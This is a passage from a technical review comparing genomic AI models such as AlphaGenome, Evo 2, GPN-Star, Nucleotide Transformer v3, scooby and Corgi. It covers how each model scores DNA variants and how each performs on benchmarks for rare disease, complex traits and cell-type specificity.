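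Google DeepMind reports two early uses. In one, Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute used AVI scores to re-examine unsolved rare disease cases and found an overlooked variant in *DNM1*, a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. AlphaGenome 1 predicted that the variant creates a false splice site and lengthens the protein, and experiments confirmed this.

The other use involved whole genomes from more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Rare variants are hard to link to a trait one at a time because so few people carry each of them. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter therefore grouped them by predicted molecular effect and tested the groups, which yielded 22% more non-coding associations, including some with blood protein levels. In a separate analysis of body mass index, he kept only the 1% of non-coding variants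 with the largest predicted impact and identified 19 regions for further study. Experiments like those done on the *DNM1* variant are still needed to confirm the mechanisms behind such associations.

Academic researchers can use the Atlas free of charge through a website or the AlphaGenome interface. Google DeepMind said at the Atlas's launch that commercial access would follow. The company has not validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

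## Rivals that learn from DNA sequence alone

DNA language models train on genomes alone, without the laboratory measurements used to train AlphaGenome 1. Their scores resemble evolutionary conservation, which is one of the inputs to the Atlas's AVI score. The best known is Evo 2. GPN-Star, a much smaller model that takes aligned genomes as input, has beaten AlphaGenome 1 in several published tests. Nucleotide Transformer v3 is a hybrid, trained first as a language model and then to predict tracks as well.

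### How a language model scores a variant

Training takes one of two forms. Masked training hides some of the letters, and the model uses the letters on both sides to assign a probability to A, C, G and T at each hidden position. In next-letter training, the model predicts each letter from the ones before it. Both forms adjust the model's weights so that the true letter gets a higher probability. Neither requires experiments on the DNA, so any sequenced genome can serve as training data.

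To score a variant, a masked model hides the letter in question and compares two of its probabilities:

score = log p(altered) − log p(reference)

Suppose that the reference letter is G and that the model gives G a probability of 0.90 and A a probability of 0.02 (these numbers are invented). With natural logarithms, the change from G to A scores

ln 0.02 − ln 0.90 = −3.912 − (−0.105) = −3.807

The model assigns A a probability 45 times lower than G's. At a position where G has a probability of 0.30 and A has 0.24, the same change from G to A scores only −0.22.

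For a next-letter model such as Evo 2, the comparison covers a whole window of DNA. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its letters, each given the letters before it. A variant changes its own term in the sum and can change every later term. In *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families*, the researchers took 8,000 letters centred on each variant, computed the total with and without the variant, repeated this on the complementary strand and averaged the results. The second pass helps because it lets the model predict the altered letter from the letters on its other side, which come first on the complementary strand. For insertions and deletions, the researchers trimmed or extended the window to keep both versions the same length. Otherwise the longer sequence would tend to have a lower total because it has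 more terms.

A strongly negative score means that the altered letter is unusual in that context, judging by the genomes in the training data. Natural selection is one possible reason. Harmful mutations tend to disappear from a population, so the letters that survive over millions of years show what a position can tolerate. Biologists call this limit on change evolutionary constraint.

Constraint combines a variant's effects in every tissue and at every stage of life into a single number. It does not identify the gene or tissue involved, or show whether the variant raises or lowers the gene's output, because too much of a gene's product can be as harmful as too little. For the *TAL1* mutations in leukaemia, a language model could at best flag the altered DNA as unusual, but could not predict that the mutations would switch *TAL1* on.

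A letter can also be predictable for reasons other than selection. Some mutations happen more often than others, and a genome contains many near-identical repeats. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) illustrates the effect of repeats by comparing the regulatory rankings of two small language models, Caduceus and HyenaDNA, with those of Enformer. The language models ranked transposable elements highest. These are sequences that have copied themselves around the genome, so the training data contain many versions of them. Enformer ranked promoters and enhancers highest. The two language models shared 76 of their top 100 elements with each other, but neither shared any with Enformer.

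Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, found another shortcut. They moved regulatory elements to the wrong position, changed the spacing between them and reversed their strand, then checked whether the scores of five language models fell. The scores mostly followed the proportion of A and T letters, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Caduceus and the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 even gave higher scores to elements in the wrong place. Larger versions of Evo 2 may do better, though Cheng and Zhang found that the bias towards composition grew with model size.

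### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA. The larger has 40 billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as AlphaGenome 1, and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. According to the project's code page, titled *Evo 2*, a later version with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version and runs twice as fast.

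The training data, OpenGenome2, contain about 8.8 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea, plants, animals, fungi and the viruses that infect bacteria. As a safety measure, the team left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, and Evo 2 performs poorly on them. The only human genome in the collection is the reference genome, so Evo 2 has no data on how people differ. Everything it has learned about which human variants are tolerable comes from comparisons within that genome and with other species.

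Evo 2 first trained on windows of 8,192 letters, mostly around genes, and then on longer windows, in stages up to 1 million. Most of its layers use convolutions, and some use attention, as transformers do. At a million letters, this design runs about three times as fast as a well-optimized transformer. In one test of its long context, Evo 2 retrieved a 100-letter sequence from a million letters of random DNA. But variant scoring normally uses windows of about 8,000 letters, too short to hold both a distant enhancer and its gene.

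Evo 2 can extend a DNA sequence letter by letter, score how plausible a sequence is, and supply embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the DNA inside the network. It does not output tracks, so the Evo 2 team had to use separate models that predict accessibility to design DNA with a chosen pattern of open chromatin. Evo 2 generated many candidates, and the team used those models' predictions to select among them. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that experiments confirmed such designs.

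The main variant tests used Evo 2's scores without further training, an approach called zero-shot prediction. SpliceVarDB, one of the sources in the table, collects variants with experimentally confirmed effects on splicing.

| Test | Number of variants | Evo 2's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, coding, single letters | 14,319 | Fourth (40 billion) and fifth (7 billion) |
| ClinVar, coding, other types | 1,236 | First |
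| ClinVar, non-coding, single letters | 34,761 | First |
| ClinVar, non-coding, other types | 3,894 | First |
| SpliceVarDB, in exons | 1,181 | First |
| SpliceVarDB, in introns | 3,769 | First |
| *BRCA1* experiment, non-coding, single letters | 1,125 | First |

The three models ahead of Evo 2 in the first row were AlphaMissense, ESM-1b (a protein language model) and GPN-MSA (the predecessor of GPN-Star). Evo 2 has an advantage in the second row partly because AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA cannot score insertions and deletions. None of these ranks includes AlphaGenome 1, which did not exist yet.

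Brixi and colleagues also trained a classifier on Evo 2's embeddings to recognize variants that disable *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer. It reached an auROC of 0.94 on coding variants it had not trained on. *EVEE* extends this approach to all of ClinVar, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, and reports an auROC of 0.997 on 833,000 single-letter variants. Its classifier also reached 0.991 on insertions and deletions, despite training on none. Both classifiers learn from labelled variants, so their results do not measure how well the likelihood score works on its own.

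A pooled score this high can also depend heavily on easy comparisons. A variant that cuts a protein short is usually harmful and one that leaves the protein unchanged usually is not, so a model can score well by telling types of variant apart. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes a test on farm animals in which Evo 2's auROC fell from 0.921 across all variants to 0.844 when harmful and harmless variants were of the same type.

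Evo 2's zero-shot score can be even weaker within a single gene. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the 7-billion-parameter version on *ACVRL1*, a gene involved in an inherited blood vessel disorder. On 39 variants that all the main predictors could score, the auROC was 0.708 for Evo 2, 0.847 for CADD (which combines many kinds of annotation) and 0.935 for AlphaMissense. Only 11 of these variants were benign, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the order agrees with the ClinVar result for coding variants.

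### GPN-Star and aligned genomes

Evo 2 must infer which stretches of DNA in different species correspond to each other. Biologists have already matched these stretches for many genomes by aligning them so that each column holds the letters different species have at the same position. Conservation scores such as PhyloP and PhastCons have used these alignments for about two decades. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) give a language model the alignment directly, along with a family tree of the species.

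GPN-Star is trained to predict masked letters from the surrounding sequence and the aligned letters from other species. It groups close relatives and weights each group by its evolutionary distance, since ten nearly identical genomes provide little more evidence than one. Unlike PhyloP, which scores each position separately, GPN-Star can use the neighbouring letters. This helps even at positions where every species has the same letter. Traditional scores cannot distinguish between variants there, but GPN-Star tends to give lower scores to those with more serious effects.

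Ye and colleagues also correct for mutation rates. They estimate what score a mutation would get in DNA that appears not to be under selection, and use this as the baseline for the variant's score. The correction made the scores much less dependent on mutation rate and improved most test results.

The largest GPN-Star models have 200 million parameters and took several days to train on eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Evo 2 needed more than 2,000 of the newer H100s for several months. GPN-Star has three human models, trained on alignments of vertebrates, mammals and primates. The vertebrate model is best for variants that change an amino acid, because proteins change slowly and distant species are still informative. Regulatory DNA changes faster, and the mammal and primate models do better on variants in it.

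On coding variants from ClinVar, GPN-Star's vertebrate model had the highest auPRC of the genome-wide predictors, including Evo 2, and matched ESM-1b. AlphaMissense scored higher, but it was trained on how common variants are in the population, information that laboratories also use to label variants for ClinVar. When Ye and colleagues adjusted GPN-Star's scores for variant frequency, most of the gap closed. On fine-mapped coding variants from GWAS, whose labels come from statistics instead of clinical judgement, GPN-Star beat AlphaMissense by a wide margin.

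GPN-Star's scores also helped in a search for genes linked to 34 traits in 161,822 UK Biobank participants. DeepRVAT, a method that pools the rare variants in each gene, found 402 genes on average with the scores and 383 without them. The number of findings that matched earlier, larger studies rose from 338 to 353. The gain is modest, though DeepRVAT's inputs already included AlphaMissense.

GPN-Star's main drawback is that it needs an alignment for every prediction, although the team has published scores for all possible single-letter changes in the human genome. The alignment's fixed columns also make it poorly suited to insertions, deletions and larger rearrangements, which Evo 2 handles naturally. Ye and colleagues suggest that a future model could look up related sequences as needed. *RAGenome* (2026) describes a retrieval-based language model for long sequences, and the model's weights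 are public.

### Nucleotide Transformer v3

The company InstaDeep combined language-model training with track prediction in Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). Boshar, Evans and colleagues introduced the model in December 2025 in *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale*. NTv3 has the same three-stage structure as AlphaGenome 1 and also reads up to a million letters. Its largest version has 650 million parameters.

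In the first stage, NTv3 learns to fill in masked letters in sequences from OpenGenome2, the collection that Evo 2 also used. In the second, it learns to predict 15,889 tracks from humans, mice, fruit flies and six plants, covering accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding and gene expression. It also learns to label features such as exons and splice sites in 24 species. Training on masked letters continues during this stage, so the finished model can still produce a language-model score. Each species has a fixed list of tracks, so NTv3, like AlphaGenome 1, can only make predictions for the tissues and cell types it trained on.

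Boshar and colleagues compared the largest version of NTv3 with Borzoi in two ways. First they fine-tuned NTv3 on Borzoi's own human and mouse data, with one value per 32 letters. NTv3 was up to 3% better than Borzoi on CAGE, ChIP-seq and accessibility, and up to 0.5% worse on RNA-seq. They then compared single-letter predictions on tracks that both models had trained on. NTv3 matched Borzoi on DNase-seq and ChIP-seq and was clearly better on ATAC-seq, CAGE and RNA-seq. The first comparison is fairer because the second handicaps Borzoi in the same way as Google DeepMind's single-letter test did. In the first, the two models were similarly accurate.

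NTv3's lead over ChromBPNet was larger. On DNase-seq from the HepG2 and IMR-90 cell lines, NTv3's predictions had correlations of 0.753 and 0.755 with the measured tracks, compared with 0.704 and 0.717 for ChromBPNet.

The main accuracy comparisons for NTv3 do not include AlphaGenome 1, so the two models can only be compared through their results against Borzoi. On RNA-seq in 32-letter bins, AlphaGenome 1 beat Borzoi, while NTv3 did slightly worse than Borzoi. This suggests that AlphaGenome 1 is better than NTv3 at predicting gene expression, but the two teams used different data and test procedures. NTv3's clearest advantages are its range of species, including crops, and its accuracy on short inputs. It stays accurate on inputs as short as about 8,000 letters, while Borzoi becomes less accurate on inputs shorter than those it was trained on.

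Boshar and colleagues also showed how much a model can learn from DNA alone by running the second stage twice, once from the pretrained network and once from random weights. Pretraining greatly improved the labelling of exons, splice sites and other features. It also sped up learning to predict tracks, but final accuracy was only modestly higher. Gene structure follows rules visible in the sequence, whereas an enhancer's activity in a particular tissue is hard to infer without measurements from that tissue.

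### Tests against sequence-to-function models

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between the two families. It covers variants that cause rare diseases and variants that contribute to complex traits, such as common diseases and blood measurements. OMIM and HGMD are databases of human disease variants. All the tests include Enformer and Borzoi, but only the first three include AlphaGenome 1.

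| Test, non-coding unless stated | Measure | Best model | Sequence-to-function models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease: OMIM variants against common variants | auPRC | GPN-Star (mammals) | Well behind alignment-based models |
| Rare disease: HGMD variants against common variants | auPRC | GPN-Star (mammals) | Well behind alignment-based models |
| Complex traits: causal against non-causal GWAS variants, 83 traits | auPRC | GPN-Star (mammals) | Moderate |
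| Complex traits: heritability, 106 traits, coding and non-coding | Enrichment | GPN-Star (primates) | Low |
| Complex traits: heritability by tissue, seven tissues, coding and non-coding | Enrichment | GPN-Star | Better than without tissue, still behind |

**Rare disease.** GPN-Star's lead over the sequence-to-function models was largest for variants in distant enhancers, which Ye and colleagues consider a major weakness of both AlphaGenome 1 and Evo 2. It also beat PromoterAI, a specialist model, on variants in promoters. The test favours constraint scores because its harmless group consists of variants that are common in the population, and a variant usually becomes common only if natural selection does not remove it. A sequence-to-function model may correctly predict that one of these variants halves a gene's expression in the liver, but the test will count this as a false alarm if the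 change is harmless. Finding the harmful variant in a patient's genome also requires separating harmful changes from harmless ones, though, so GPN-Star's advantage is real for that purpose.

**Complex traits.** The GWAS test does not have this problem, because its labels come from fine-mapping. GPN-Star still came first, and Evo 2 had limited predictive value. In *Benchmarking DNA Sequence Models for Causal Regulatory Variant Prediction in Human Genetics*, Benegas, Eraslan and Song (2025) had assembled an earlier test set, TraitGym, with regulatory variants for 113 single-gene traits and 83 complex ones. According to Ye and colleagues, Evo 2 did poorly on complex traits there too. Yet it came first on non-coding variants from ClinVar, probably because many of the harmful ones disrupt splicing, which Evo 2 predicts well, while GWAS variants more often lie in enhancers. Benegas and Song also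 worked on GPN-Star, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

The heritability tests don't require deciding which individual variants are causal. They measure how much of the inherited variation in a trait comes from the 0.1% of common variants with the most extreme scores. If that 0.1% explained 2% of the heritability, the enrichment would be 20. Enformer and Borzoi did poorly when the researchers combined their scores across all tracks, but consistently improved with only tracks from a relevant tissue, such as the brain for psychiatric traits. Part of their weakness therefore comes from averaging over cells where the variant has no effect.

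GPN-Star has no tissue setting, so Ye and colleagues approximated one by keeping only high-scoring variants near genes or regulatory elements specific to a tissue. This helped for most tissues, including brain and blood, but did not consistently beat using the score alone. Even so, GPN-Star outperformed Enformer and Borzoi in all seven tissues.

**eQTLs.** The sequence-to-function models have better evidence for eQTLs. AlphaGenome 1 usually predicts the direction of an eQTL's effect correctly. A likelihood score cannot predict direction, though it could still help to separate causal eQTLs from neighbouring variants. *The Dark Regulome* found some agreement with eQTLs among the elements that its two language models ranked highest. Ye and colleagues did not test eQTLs, and they regard laboratory measurements as essential for studying molecular effects and regulation in particular tissues.

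Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of AlphaGenome 2 with Evo 2, GPN-Star or NTv3. The papers on all three appeared before AlphaGenome 2's release, and the models Gayoso and colleagues single out as weaker are fine-tuned versions of AlphaGenome 1 and models trained on single-cell data. Distant enhancers would be the most informative first test, because GPN-Star had its largest lead there and AlphaGenome 2's developers report progress in linking such enhancers to their genes. That progress may not make the model better at recognizing which variants cause disease.

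## Earlier models for single cell types

Evo 2 and GPN-Star give each variant one score for the whole body. Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1 make a separate prediction for each tissue or cell type in their training data, but Gayoso and colleagues observe that AlphaGenome 1 has difficulty distinguishing closely related cell types. AlphaGenome 1 can also predict only a fixed set of tracks. Before November 2026, researchers had tried to address these problems in two ways, by training on single-cell data and by giving the model a description of the cell as a second input.

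### Why fixed outputs blur related cell types

In a model with fixed outputs, all the output heads receive the same internal description of the DNA, as *Fine-tuning Borzoi with Single-Cell Epigenetics* explains, so only their weights can make one cell type differ from another. Before the final conversion to a positive value, the gap between the predictions for cell types A and B is essentially

difference at position i = (w_A − w_B) · hᵢ

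Here hᵢ is the shared list of numbers for position i, and w_A and w_B are the two sets of weights. Suppose A contains a transcription factor that B lacks. If nothing in hᵢ represents that factor's motif, no choice of weights will give the right difference.

Training does little to encourage such features. The part of AlphaGenome 1's loss that compares totals is P − T ln P, where P is the predicted total and T is the measured total. If a stretch of DNA has a signal of 100 in cell type A and 110 in cell type B (invented numbers), predicting 105 for both adds only about 0.12 to the loss for each. Predicting 50 for A adds 19.3, about 160 times as much. Getting the overall level right therefore reduces the loss far more than separating A from B. The small extra term for differences between tissues applies only to RNA-seq.

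The average over many cell types is also a surprisingly good prediction for a new one. Aksu and Vingron (2026), in *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation*, averaged the DNase-seq signal at each position over their training cell types and used it as a prediction for human embryonic stem cells. The correlation with the measured signal was 0.846, compared with 0.875 for their best model. A high score on a track can thus hide almost complete ignorance of what is special about the cell type. A stricter test, similar to the one on cell-type differences that AlphaGenome 1 took, uses only the departures from each gene's average:

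difference score for cell type k = correlation over genes of (measuredₖ − average measured) with (predictedₖ − average predicted)

For a cell state outside the fixed list, a user can choose the nearest track, as Google DeepMind did for microglia, or train a new output head on data from the missing cell type. A new head requires measurements and another training run for every new dataset. A list of labels also represents gradual change poorly, such as the continuous series of states a developing red blood cell passes through.

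Aksu and Vingron point out that a model with fixed outputs produces all its tracks in one run, which saves computation when the aim is only to score variants. The separate weights can also absorb technical differences between experiments.

### Training on single cells

An early single-cell model, seq2cells, adapted Enformer to predict each cell's gene expression. It had a separate output for every cell, so the model grew with the dataset. Hingerl, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *scooby*, replaced these outputs with one small network, a decoder, that serves all cells. Their model, also called scooby, works in three steps:

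1. A separate program compresses each cell's RNA and accessibility measurements into a short list of numbers, the cell embedding.
2. Borzoi converts the DNA into a sequence embedding, with one list of numbers for every 32 letters.
3. The decoder combines the two embeddings and predicts the RNA-seq and ATAC-seq tracks for that cell.

Hingerl and colleagues trained the main version on RNA and open chromatin measurements from each of 63,683 bone marrow cells. They left Borzoi's original weights unchanged and added small trainable matrices to its layers, a form of fine-tuning that takes little computation. Training took two days on eight GPUs.

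Because single-cell data are sparse, scooby's average correlation with individual cells was only 0.15 for RNA and 0.11 for accessibility. When the researchers averaged each cell's measurements over its 100 nearest neighbours, the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.70. For whole cell types, the predicted and measured expression of withheld genes had an average correlation of 0.86. After the researchers subtracted the averages, the correlation was 0.54, so scooby captured a good part of the differences between types of blood cell.

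When the team removed the matrices added to Borzoi's layers, scooby's difference score fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so Borzoi's original features evidently lacked some of the information that distinguishes these cells. The team also tested a version that replaced the decoder with fixed outputs for pseudobulks of the same data. The full model did only as well as this version or slightly better, so working cell by cell added little accuracy for cell types already in the training data.

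Scooby did allow predictions for cells outside its training data. Hingerl and colleagues trained the model and built the cell embeddings without normoblasts, the last stage of red blood cell development in their dataset. They then gave the trained model normoblast embeddings. The correlation across genes was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on normoblasts. Normoblasts resemble the erythroblasts that remained in the training data, and the researchers do not expect scooby to work on drastically different cell types.

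To test predictions of variant effects, the team trained another version of scooby on the OneK1K blood data. On eQTLs from GTEx whole blood, which was measured in bulk, scooby's predicted effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the measured ones, slightly below Borzoi's 0.47. On OneK1K eQTLs, scooby did significantly better than Borzoi, even though the team used the best-matching cell-type tracks for Borzoi.

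Most of scooby's predicted effects were too small to use. When Hingerl and colleagues discarded predicted changes of less than 3.5% in the GTEx test, the correlation rose to 0.78 and 91.6% of the remaining predictions had the right direction. But scooby predicted the direction correctly for only 23% of all the eQTLs, apparently because negligible predictions were counted as failures. If so, only about a quarter of the eQTLs passed the threshold. The share was highest close to the start of the gene and fell with distance, a known weakness of sequence models. A near-zero score from scooby is therefore poor evidence that a variant has no effect.

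The researchers also checked whether scooby could identify the cell type in which a variant acts. For variants with predicted effects that differed between cell types, they ranked the cell types by the size of the effect and compared the top ones with those where OneK1K had a fine-mapped eQTL. Scooby was more precise than Borzoi and also beat two simple rules, which ranked cell types by the accessibility of the DNA nearest the variant or by the expression of the target gene. This is fairly direct evidence of cell-type specificity, but the eQTL labels are imperfect, since a rare cell type may lack an eQTL only because OneK1K contained too few of its cells.

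For example, the variant rs143664050 reduces expression of the gene *TES* in blood. Scooby's bone marrow model predicted a loss of open chromatin and lower *TES* expression in monocytes, but almost no effect in erythroblasts. The variant appears to break a binding site for the transcription factor SPI1, which monocytes produce and erythroblasts do not.

Decima, from the biotechnology company Genentech, has far broader coverage but less detailed output. Lal, Karollus and colleagues introduced it in *Decoding sequence determinants of gene expression in diverse cellular and disease states*. They too started from Borzoi, and fine-tuned it on RNA measurements from more than 22 million cells. According to RNA-Seq Blog, they added up the measurements for each combination of cell type, tissue, disease and study. Genentech's *decima-data* lists 8,856 of these totals, called pseudobulks, and 18,457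 genes. Decima predicts one expression value per pseudobulk from the DNA around a gene, so its output does not show accessibility or splicing.

Decima covers disease states, so users can compare a diseased cell with its healthy counterpart. Lal and colleagues evaluated the model on 1,811 withheld genes, both across genes within each pseudobulk and across pseudobulks for each gene. The second comparison is the harder test of cell-type specificity. They also report that Decima can predict the effects of non-coding variants in particular cell types. But its outputs are still a fixed list, and the model needs more training to cover a cell state outside the 8,856 pseudobulks.

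Borzoi's developers took a similar approach with Borzoi Prime, described in *Predicting cell type-specific coverage profiles from DNA sequence*. They trained it on human and mouse single-cell atlases, aggregating the cells by type. RNA molecules can end at different places in different tissues, and the new data improved the model's predictions of these end points, even when the team tested it on the original bulk data.

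### Adding a description of the cell

The other remedy, conditioning, adds a description of the cell to the model's input. The model can then make different predictions for the same DNA in different cells, and a new cell type needs only a new description. Scooby uses cell embeddings as the description. Other models use measurements that are easier to interpret, such as the expression of known regulators or chromatin accessibility.

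Corgi, which Aksu and Vingron developed at the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics, uses the expression of 2,891 regulatory genes, including those for transcription factors, chromatin modifiers and RNA-binding proteins. It reads about 524,000 letters of DNA and predicts 16 kinds of measurement, including RNA-seq, accessibility, histone marks and methylation, with one value per 64 letters.

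Corgi combines the two inputs through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which rescales and shifts the numbers inside the network:

new value = γ(c) × old value + β(c)

Here c is the list of regulator levels, and the network learns how to compute γ and β from it. In an invented example, a feature that detects the motif of the blood regulator GATA1 has a value of 4 at some position. In an erythroblast, where γ = 1 and β = 0, the value stays 4. In a monocyte, where γ = 0 and β = 0, it becomes 0, and the later layers process the position as if the motif were absent. In practice, the γ and β for each feature can depend on a combination of regulators. The calculation resembles the biology, where a binding site matters only if the cell makes the protein that binds it.

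Corgi applies FiLM in both its convolutional and transformer layers, so the cell type affects how it processes the DNA at several stages. Scooby adds its cell embedding only in the decoder, after Borzoi has processed the sequence, so all cells share one sequence embedding, much as all the tracks of a fixed-output model do.

Aksu and Vingron tested Corgi on withheld DNA, withheld cell types and both together.

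| Withheld from training | Expression across genes (r) | Difference score (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| DNA sequences | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes because a gene's usual expression level is a good guide to its level in a new cell type. The second column shows that Corgi predicted some of what was specific to a cell type it had not trained on, even for new DNA, but missed most of it.

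A related model, Corgi+, does imputation, which means predicting a measurement that nobody has made in a particular cell type. In addition to the regulator levels, it receives the RNA-seq track for the region and the average signal across the training cell types. It beat two earlier methods, Avocado and EpiGePT, on 11 of 12 kinds of track. However, its highest median correlation with the measured departures from the average was only 0.48.

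Corgi's predictions correlated significantly with the measured effects of fine-mapped GTEx eQTLs in nine training tissues and five withheld ones. The correlations fell when the researchers replaced each tissue's regulator levels with those of K562, a leukaemia cell line, so Corgi does use these levels to predict a variant's effect. For variants far from the gene, histone marks gave more reliable predictions than RNA did. Because Corgi predicts all its measurements for every cell type, a user can combine the two.

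Corgi responded much less to changes in one regulator at a time. The researchers could not accurately predict the effects of experimentally removing a single regulator from a cell. One possible reason is that a single change has little weight among 2,891 numbers. Another is that removing a regulator alters the levels of others, which the calculation does not account for.

Several models take chromatin accessibility as the second input. EpiBERT, which Javed and colleagues (2025) describe in *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions*, first learns to fill in hidden stretches of accessibility data from the DNA and the remaining data. After fine-tuning, it predicted gene expression about as accurately as Enformer and also worked on cell states outside its training data. GET also combines accessibility with DNA sequence to predict expression in new human cell types,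 according to *MUSS* (2026). Accessibility data is highly informative, but fewer public datasets exist for it than for RNA.

### Were these models better than Borzoi?

Gayoso and colleagues say that neither remedy alone had been shown to substantially improve cell-type specificity or variant prediction over models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1. The results the other teams reported mostly support this claim.

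| Test | New model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-blood eQTL effects (Spearman) | Scooby 0.45 | Borzoi 0.47 |
| Expression across genes (r) | Corgi 0.84 | Borzoi 0.87 |
| Expression differences between cell types (r) | Corgi 0.42 | Borzoi 0.47 |
| Expression across genes (r) | Scooby 0.87 | seq2cells 0.77 |
| Expression differences between cell types (r) | Scooby 0.55 | seq2cells 0.43 |
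| Tracks of all kinds (Spearman) | Corgi 0.43 | EpiGePT 0.22 |

Corgi's large gains are over seq2cells and EpiGePT, which were weaker than Borzoi or built for a narrower purpose. Corgi was about equal to Borzoi on individual tracks and slightly worse on gene expression, including differences between cell types. Its advantage over Borzoi is that it can make predictions for new cell types without more training. EpiBERT compares with Enformer in the same way.

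Scooby's results on OneK1K are the main evidence against the claim. It predicted eQTL effects in immune cells and identified the cell types involved better than Borzoi did. But scooby combines single-cell training with conditioning, so its results don't strictly contradict a claim about either one alone. Scooby was also trained on OneK1K's expression data and Borzoi was not, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that dataset. For example, single-cell RNA-seq often records mainly the end of each RNA molecule, and scooby learned to reproduce this pattern. Decima is harder to judge because the abstract of Lal and colleagues' paper gives no margin over Borzoi.

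*Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* compared versions of a model with and without methylation data from the matching cell type. Adding the data barely changed predictions at most locations but greatly improved some, and an average over the genome could easily hide those gains. In their review of the field, *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) also call generalization across cellular contexts inconsistent.

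There is less evidence about AlphaGenome 1, because the main comparisons for scooby and Corgi do not include it. AlphaGenome 1 scored 0.57 on differences in gene expression between cell types and scooby scored 0.54, but the two tests used different cells and genes. Distinguishing liver from brain is easier than distinguishing two kinds of blood cell, so these scores do not show which model is better.

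Gayoso and colleagues attribute AlphaGenome 2's sharper predictions to conditioning from the earliest layers together with much more training data. Corgi already had conditioning throughout its network but did not outperform Borzoi, which suggests that the design was not enough by itself. Unlike Borzoi, Corgi was trained without mouse measurements or transcription factor ChIP-seq.

Gayoso and colleagues compared AlphaGenome 2 with two specialised models in their own benchmarks. These are most likely Decima and scooby, since the preprint describes one as trained on single-cell data and the other as both trained on such data and conditioned. Alexander Karollus co-wrote the papers on Decima, scooby and AlphaGenome 2, so the group making the comparison was familiar with the older models.

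## What outside tests of the original AlphaGenome found

The developers of scooby and Corgi left AlphaGenome 1 out of their main comparisons, but other groups have tested it on their own data since its June 2025 preview. Some of the failures they found come from poorly matched cell types, which AlphaGenome 2's conditioning is meant to fix. Others arise in predicting gene expression from DNA sequence, and would remain even with the right cell type.

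### Personal genomes

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that Enformer and three other models often got the direction wrong when predicting which people express a gene more strongly. Avsec and colleagues had not tested AlphaGenome 1 on this task, but Shen did within three months of the preview.

Shen used genomes and gene expression data from 953 GTEx donors. He chose 300 genes in ten equal groups according to how well Elastic Net, a form of linear regression, could predict their expression from people's variants. The groups ranged from genes that Elastic Net could not predict to genes where it explained more than half of the variation in expression. For each person, AlphaGenome 1 received a million DNA letters from each of their two copies of the region, and Shen averaged the two predictions.

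The correlation between predicted and measured gene expression was significantly higher for AlphaGenome 1 than for Enformer in 1,374 gene–tissue pairs and significantly lower in 430. For the gene *CUTALP* in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome 1. The typical gain was much smaller. AlphaGenome 1's median correlation was 0.07 higher than Enformer's.

AlphaGenome 1's predictions were still in the wrong direction in 28% of pairs. Some of these errors are probably noise, because Shen deliberately included genes whose nearby variants explain little of the variation in expression, and for those genes the sign is close to random. The comparison with Enformer also slightly favours AlphaGenome 1, which had trained on average expression in every GTEx tissue. Enformer has no GTEx tracks, so Shen had to train a regression on its embeddings.

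AlphaGenome 1 significantly beat Elastic Net in only 218 pairs and a random forest in 63. The two simpler models had an advantage because they learned from other people's expression of the same gene, but they cannot predict expression for a gene without such data. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* found that giving large models individual data does not solve the problem for new genes either.

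A deep network may have an advantage over simpler models because it can represent variants whose effects do not simply add up. Shen therefore looked at 300 genes for which the random forest had clearly beaten Elastic Net. AlphaGenome 1 beat Elastic Net in 99 gene–tissue pairs from this set but never beat the random forest. However, he had chosen these genes because the random forest did well on them.

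The top gene in this comparison was *ABI3*. In fibroblasts, AlphaGenome 1 and the random forest both reached correlations of about 0.45, while Elastic Net's was slightly negative. Both of the better models gave the most weight to the same C-to-T change, and their predictions split people into a high group and a low group. Within each group, however, the two models' predictions hardly agreed, and the other variants that mattered differed between the models. Most of their success for this gene may therefore come from one variant.

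AlphaGenome 1 has a track for each GTEx tissue, so a missing cell type cannot explain most of its errors in Shen's test. The model seems to have difficulty predicting how several variants in the same person together affect a gene. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) also lists such combined effects among the model's important limitations.

### Reporter assays

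A massively parallel reporter assay tests thousands of short DNA sequences at once. Researchers attach each sequence to a reporter gene with a unique barcode, put these into cells and count the barcoded RNA. Comparing two sequences that differ by one letter shows the effect of that change without confusion from linkage disequilibrium. But the sequences are tested outside their usual place in the genome, so the assay does not show how the change affects its own gene.

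In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran such an assay in neurons grown from human stem cells. Of the 38,968 variants they measured, 1,018 (2.6%) significantly changed activity. They then used several models to try to pick out these variants. The right-hand columns of the table cover the 2,711 variants in elements whose activity differed significantly from that of scrambled DNA.

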